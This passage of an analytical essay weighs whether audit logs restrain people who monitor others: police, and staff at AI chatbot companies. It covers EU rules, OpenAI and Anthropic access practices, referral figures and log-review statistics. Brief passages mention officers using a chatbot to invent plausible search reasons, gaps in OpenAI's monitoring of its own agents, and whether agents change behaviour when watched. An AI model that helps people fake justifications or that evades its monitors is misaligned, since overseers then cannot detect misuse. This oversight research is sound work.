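Even those authorities will get less information about police systems than the public gets about other systems. The closed entries don't describe a system's data and operating logic or summarize the user's assessment of how it affects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Annex 8* also doesn't require instructions for use for these systems. In any case, a register shows which systems an authority has, but not what its staff do with them.

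Most of this does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Duty | Legal starting date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build logging into new police and border systems, and keep the logs | 2 December 2027 | Does not apply yet |
| Bring older systems made for public authorities into line | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly | Does not apply yet |
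| Register high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading | No working EU register |

The registration date is disputed because the 2026 regulation did not postpone the article on registration. Henning (2026) notes in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that companies might therefore have had to register by August 2026, in a database the Commission does not plan to open until the second half of 2027. A company could reply that it has nothing to register yet, because the rules defining a high-risk system are also postponed, until December 2027.

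A 2016 EU directive on police data covers some of the gap. It requires member states to make police log each time someone consults personal data in an automated system. The log must make it possible to establish the time, the justification and, as far as possible, who looked. Data protection authorities can demand to see these logs, but the directive does not require police to publish them or make them tamper-evident.

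## How far the evidence supports auditable AI monitoring

Companies that run AI chatbots already monitor far more people than any police force does. They publish a lot about how their users break the rules but very little about how their own staff behave.

### What outsiders can see today

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its staff or contractors may read a conversation to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle a legal matter, or to improve the company's models. Users can opt out of the last of these uses. OpenAI also says on its help page that only authorised people with a need to know get access, and that it monitors and logs all such access. But it does not explain on that page who reads the log, how often, or what happens to an employee who opens a conversation without a good reason.

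Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a narrower rule. It says its employees cannot read conversations by default, except those that users share as feedback and those that designated safety staff need to see to enforce its usage policy. If users let the company train models on their chats, a small number of staff may also read them, but only after software has removed the users' account details, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

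Many of the people who read ChatGPT conversations are there to rate the chatbot's replies, not to look for wrongdoing. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to do this with real users' conversations. The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what the chatbot has stored about the user, which sometimes hints at where she lives (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI first uses software to remove personal details, and admits that the software can miss some. A contractor who is given anonymous conversations can't easily look up a former partner, but he might recognise her if he were given one of hers. OpenAI did not answer when a reporter asked where it had told users about these readers, and pointed to a help page only after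 the article appeared.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors for dangerous behaviour. Classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), lists of banned terms and other tools scan what users write. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police. Users can appeal against bans. The reviewers may be overstretched, since the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

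OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not break the figure down by country, give an earlier figure for comparison or say how many referrals led to charges. In a Brazilian case that OpenAI cited as a success, police held a man for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without the chatbot's replies. An auditor would need both sides of the conversation to judge whether the referral was fair. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these details.

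Anthropic has made referrals too, but its transparency page gives no total. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two that became public. In August a man told Claude he had bought a rifle and meant to kill the company's chief executive. Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday, and the man later said he had been joking. Six weeks afterwards, deputies in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. She reportedly said she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa criticises Anthropic for not publishing who makes these decisions, what threshold they apply or what happens to the conversations they decide not to report, though he does not object to either referral.

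Both companies publish more about government requests. OpenAI received 71 requests for user data in the second half of 2024, according to its report for that period, and 309 a year later. According to its later report, it disclosed data in 209 of those 309 cases, including 62 of the 75 requests for conversation content but only one of the ten emergency requests. It received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received 29 requests in the second half of 2025, seven of which only asked it to preserve data, and it handed over data in nine cases.

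Neither company's transparency page has any figures on misuse by staff, such as how many conversations employees opened without a valid reason. The pages also don't say how much of the access log anyone checked, or whether anyone lost access as a result. No case of an AI company employee snooping on a user's chats appears to have become public, but this is weak evidence of good behaviour because outsiders have almost no way to detect misuse. Outside reviewers who tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in 2026 found gaps in its coverage, and the company then expanded the coverage.

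### Five conditions

The studies of police, hospitals and governments suggest five conditions under which visibility restrains watchers. The record has to cover everything they do, because body cameras did little where officers chose when to record. Somebody must have a reason to read it, as unpaid labourers in Indonesia did, unlike most of their neighbours. A penalty has to be likely, as it was for Brazilian mayors who faced prosecutors. Some control should block misuse before it happens, since a log alone helps only afterwards. Finally, the watcher's superiors must not be able to suppress the record or silence its reader, because the chief is sometimes the offender.

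The table applies these conditions to the main proposals for auditable monitoring, and to what OpenAI says it does now.

| Design | Complete coverage | Auditor with a reason to look | Likely sanction | Barrier before misuse | Protection from superiors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's present rules for staff | Yes, by its own account, since it logs all access | Unknown, because it has not said who reads the log | Unknown, because it publishes no penalties | Partly, since only authorised staff get access | No, because the company controls the log and its readers |
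| Tamper-evident log with outside witnesses | Partly. It exposes later deletions but not actions that nobody logged | No. Witnesses check the mathematics, not the reasons for searches | No. Punishment is still up to the employer | No. A logged search with a false reason goes ahead | Partly. A chief can't erase an entry but can make sure nobody reads it |
| Proof that a judge authorised access | Partly. An agency and a company can collude to record nothing | Partly. The company can check the proof, but the target doesn't know about it | Partly. A missing proof is good evidence, but a prosecutor must act | Yes, if the company refuses requests without a proof | Yes, because the judge does not work for the agency |
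| Attested software with published code | Partly. It confirms which program runs, not that the program logs everything | Partly. Researchers may look for faults, but nobody has to | Partly. Users' devices can cut off the operator, but no individual pays | Yes, if the program gives staff no way to read the data | Partly. The operator may own the keys that prove the software is genuine |
| Tracker that shows people who opened their records | Partly. It covers only connected databases | Yes. The person watched knows whom to suspect | No in Estonia, where fines are small and rare | No. The official reads the record first | Partly. A manager can't hide an entry, but the institution gets to explain it |
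| Automated review that locks out suspicious users | Partly. It reads only logged searches | Partly. The software reads everything, but a busy manager may clear alerts unread | Partly. Access stops at once, and the rest depends on the department | Partly. It stops the eleventh search, not the first | No. The department decides whether to restore access |
| Treaty inspection device that both sides examine | Mostly. All its data leaves through one channel, but inspectors also have eyes and memories | Yes. The host wants to protect its secrets | Yes. The host can expel inspectors, though this may wreck the treaty | Yes. The host reads each message before it leaves | Yes. The host does not answer to the inspectors' government |

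The treaty device works best because a government can take the equipment apart and refuse to let the inspectors back in, while a ChatGPT user can do neither. The less able people are to inspect a monitoring system or refuse it, the more an outside body has to do so for them.

Some of the designs would work better together. Suppose an AI company publishes the software that controls staff access and uses attestation to prove that this is the software it runs. The software opens a conversation if an automated flag, a support request or a legal demand already exists for it, and otherwise requires a second employee's approval. It records each access in a log that outside witnesses can check for deletions. The user learns of the access after 90 days, unless a regulator agrees that telling her would endanger someone. The regulator can also suspend an employee's access and demand the full log. An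 employee who wanted to read a former girlfriend's chats would then need an accomplice or a faked flag, and she would find out three months later.

Evidence supports most parts of auditable AI monitoring separately. Prior approval seems to have nearly ended improper bulk searches at the FBI, and a quick personal warning stopped most repeat offences at a hospital. But nobody has tested all the parts together, and the regulator is the hardest to get right. MI5 misled Britain's commissioner even though he had strong legal powers over it.

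### When software reads every entry

Hardly anyone reads search logs, which is one of their main weaknesses, and AI could remove it. Suppose 10 of a department's 10,000 searches are improper. An auditor who reads a random 2% of the searches has about an 18% chance of picking at least one improper one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Reading 20% raises the chance to about 89%. Software can read all 10,000, so it misses only the improper searches it fails to recognise.

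Even mediocre software could beat a careful human on this measure. A human who recognises every improper search he reads, but reads only a fifth of the log, will find two of the ten on average. Software that reads the whole log and recognises 60% of them will find six. The difference matters most for someone who misuses the system once. With a 2% sample, his chance of detection is at most 2%. In the earlier example, the department punishes half the offenders it detects and a sanction costs $20,000, so his expected loss is at most $200. With the software, it would be $6,000.

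A single improper search is the hardest kind for software to recognise. An officer who looks up one plate 400 times stands out in any log, but one who looks up a neighbour once and enters "theft" as the reason looks like any other officer. To detect that search, the software needs records outside the log, such as case files or staff rosters. Officers can also use AI to hide misuse. One who used to enter "la la la la" as a reason could ask a chatbot for a believable reason for every search, so auditors should rely less on the reasons officers give and more on records officers do not control.

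Evidence on how accurately software reviews logs is limited. The best result comes from the hospital email trial, where the software raised no false alarms, but nobody counted the breaches it missed. Flock's audit tool has caught some offenders, but outsiders who don't know its criteria can't estimate how many it misses or how many honest officers it flags.

Classifiers that monitor users offer an indirect comparison. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest tool for finding images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones. If an older tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 200, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%. AI can therefore considerably reduce the work reviewers waste on false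 flags. The comparison is limited because whether a plate search is proper depends on why the officer ran it, while an image is abusive regardless of who looks at it.

Appeals give another rough measure of error. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in its earlier figures for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals and the company overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, since many people with a good case won't appeal, but it is unlikely to be as high as 11%, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to try. The company judges its own appeals, so neither figure is an independent check.

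Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms because someone has to check the entries the software did not flag. Suppose the software missed every improper search in the log that contains ten. An investigator would have to check about 2,600 randomly chosen entries against case files to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Planting fake improper searches takes less work. If an outside tester adds 50 to the log and the software flags 30, its detection rate is about 60%, at least for misuse that resembles the fakes.

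### False alarms and searches with nobody behind them

In a large system, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. If the software recognises 60% of the ten improper searches and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 proper ones, it will produce six real alerts and about 100 false ones. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each alert will need more than 26 hours to clear them, which is manageable. But if most alerts are false, reviewers will be tempted to dismiss them without looking. Honest officers who repeatedly have to explain themselves may also search less, as FBI employees reportedly did.

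Each false alarm in chatbot monitoring is itself harmful, because a stranger then reads an innocent person's private conversation. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them would send about 9,000 people's conversations to human reviewers. This would require more reviewers, each of whom could misuse what they read.

AI agents create a different problem, because a log normally identifies the person who ran a search. A detective may soon tell an agent to "find out everything about the people at this address" and let it run hundreds of searches. An auditor can't tell who wanted those searches if the log lists them under the agent's name. If they appear under the detective's name, he can deny having asked for a particular one, such as a search on his former wife. An adequate log would record who gave the instruction, its exact wording,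 and the steps that led from it to each search. The department would also need a rule that whoever gives an instruction is responsible for the resulting searches.

Agents would also make logs much longer. If officers run 10,000 searches and agents run a million, software that wrongly flags one search in a thousand will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and ten improper searches by officers will be easy to miss among them. Separate logs for people and agents would help, provided officers could not hide their searches by having an agent run them.

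Continuous analysis may leave no search to record. When a classifier scans users' messages at OpenAI, or police software checks every camera for "suspicious" travel, no employee has to search for a particular person. The software flags someone, and a search log would record at most that an employee opened the alert. To learn why the software flagged that person, an auditor would also need the rules it applied, a history of who changed them and when, and the alerts that staff dismissed. Someone who added a vague description of his former partner's car to a watch list could follow her without running a search.

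People may not know that a system has collected anything. A Fortune (2025) article about contractors who read what people tell Meta's chatbots also reports that Microsoft's contractors often heard children's voices because Xbox consoles had started recording by accident. A log of which recordings the contractors opened would not have shown that the company should never have had them.

### Where the evidence about people may not apply

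Most of the evidence concerns public employees, and staff at AI companies differ from them in ways that could make visibility work better or worse. A police officer who loses his job may also lose his pension and career. A short-term contractor has less to lose, so the same chance of detection should deter him less, but contractors who see no names also have less opportunity to snoop on particular people. Some engineers at an AI company may be able to change the software that keeps the log, which few police officers could do, so it is more important for engineers that outsiders can check the log for alterations.

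A bigger difference is that outsiders cannot force an AI company to hand over its records as they forced police departments to. Freedom of information laws in the United States apply to government bodies, so the reporters who found stalkers in Florida's plate reader logs would have no legal right to a log of staff access at Anthropic or OpenAI. Without a regulator, a lawsuit or a leak, the company decides what anyone sees, and it may lose customers by admitting misuse.

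Employees who look for problems inside a company also depend on it for their jobs. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. They belonged to a safety team involved in investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers the researchers' public letter and the company's response. The dispute was not about staff reading users' chats. OpenAI may have had good grounds, and the episode shows that an AI company will impose a severe sanction over information rules. But other employees considering reporting misuse can't easily tell whether the company would treat them as auditors or as rule-breakers.

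Deterrence may not apply to AI agents in any ordinary sense. The formula p × q × L describes someone who fears a loss, and an agent has no salary or reputation to protect. Developers can retrain, restrict or switch off an agent, but these are repairs rather than punishments. The finding that mayors steal less when they expect an audit is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it knows someone is monitoring it. The people who deploy the agent can still be deterred if the log connects its actions to them.

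Treaty inspectors are a different case because their own government might order them to steal secrets. Their employer would then reward the misuse, and only the host country could punish it.

Findings about safeguards that work without fear of detection should apply best to AI monitoring. The FBI's new default setting, for example, reduced accidental searches whether or not employees worried about being caught. An AI company that makes users' conversations unreadable to staff by default should get a similar benefit. Evidence about the effects of shame, career concerns and prosecutors is a much less reliable guide to what would happen at such a company.

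### Audit the archive or keep less of it

Some critics think companies and police should collect less data, and that making monitoring auditable is the wrong goal. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warns that ChatGPT has created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", because people tell it about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she mainly worries about advertisers using this material to manipulate people. She compares OpenAI with Facebook, which promised early users control of their data and a vote on its policies but did not keep those promises for long. An access log gives little protection if the company changes the rules about what counts as proper access.

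The strongest argument for collecting less is that nobody can misuse data that doesn't exist. Deletion protects against dishonest employees, hackers and future governments, and it needs no auditor. It also limits authorised uses, which an audit for rule-breaking wouldn't flag. Government requests to OpenAI have risen elevenfold in 18 months. All of them may be lawful, and user growth may explain part of the rise, but fewer people's conversations would be reaching the authorities if OpenAI had deleted them sooner.

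People who favour auditable monitoring reply that keeping less data also reduces protection. OpenAI argues that some risks become clear only from a pattern across several conversations, and a company that deleted each conversation overnight would lose that pattern. If a user plans an attack over two months, 30 days of history would cover only half of it. Deletion can also destroy evidence against the watchers, because an investigator may need to read a conversation to judge whether an employee had a good reason to open it.

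The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a company can delete conversations quickly and keep the access log for years. OpenAI already does roughly this with temporary chats, keeping a copy for up to 30 days if needed for safety purposes. If it kept all conversations for 30 days instead of a year, an employee could see about 92% less of a user's past at any one time, and the log would still show that the employee had looked. To preserve evidence, the software could keep any conversation that an employee had opened.

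The remaining disagreement is about how useful the older data is, and the companies have published little that would help settle it. OpenAI could report how many of its 200 referrals depended on conversations more than 30 days old. If only five did, the case for keeping everyone's older conversations for this purpose would be weak, but if 150 did, people who want quick deletion would have to explain why the added privacy justified losing those referrals. Until such figures are published, the evidence from human watchers favours collecting less wherever the benefit is doubtful, because audits have reduced misuse in many places without eliminating it anywhere.

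### Whether safeguards help monitoring to spread

Visible safeguards may also make monitoring more acceptable, and so lead to more of it. A city council that would reject a network of cameras may approve one that comes with audits and a public log. Even if the safeguards work, total misuse can rise if the system grows. Suppose a department runs 10,000 searches a year, of which ten (0.1%) are improper. New audits halve the rate to 0.05%, and the council then lets the department expand to 50,000 searches. The department now runs 25 improper searches a year, and nearly 40,000 more lawful ones that some residents may also object to.

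The argument is most convincing where the safeguard is easy to advertise and hard to check. Flock's chief executive has cited audit logs as evidence that its safeguards work, although many departments were not reading their logs. A chatbot company could publish a safety report that leaves out error rates and staff misuse, and use it to defend scanning more conversations. OpenAI has promised to share "meaningful findings", but it can choose which findings qualify.

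But in several cases safeguards helped to limit monitoring rather than legitimise it. Publishing plate reader logs helped to turn cities against the cameras, and the FBI ran far fewer searches for Americans as its controls became stricter. In both cases the safeguard revealed embarrassing facts or made searching harder, and someone outside had the power to stop the system. Safeguards seem more likely to legitimise monitoring when they reveal only good news.

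Researchers could test this more directly by describing a proposed camera network to a city's residents, telling a random half that outsiders will audit every search, and comparing support between the two halves. If mentioning the audit raised support even when residents were told that nobody would act on its findings, they would be responding to the appearance of oversight. A council can guard against the same mistake by approving a system only for a fixed period and deciding in advance how much misuse or how many unread alerts would make it switch the system off.
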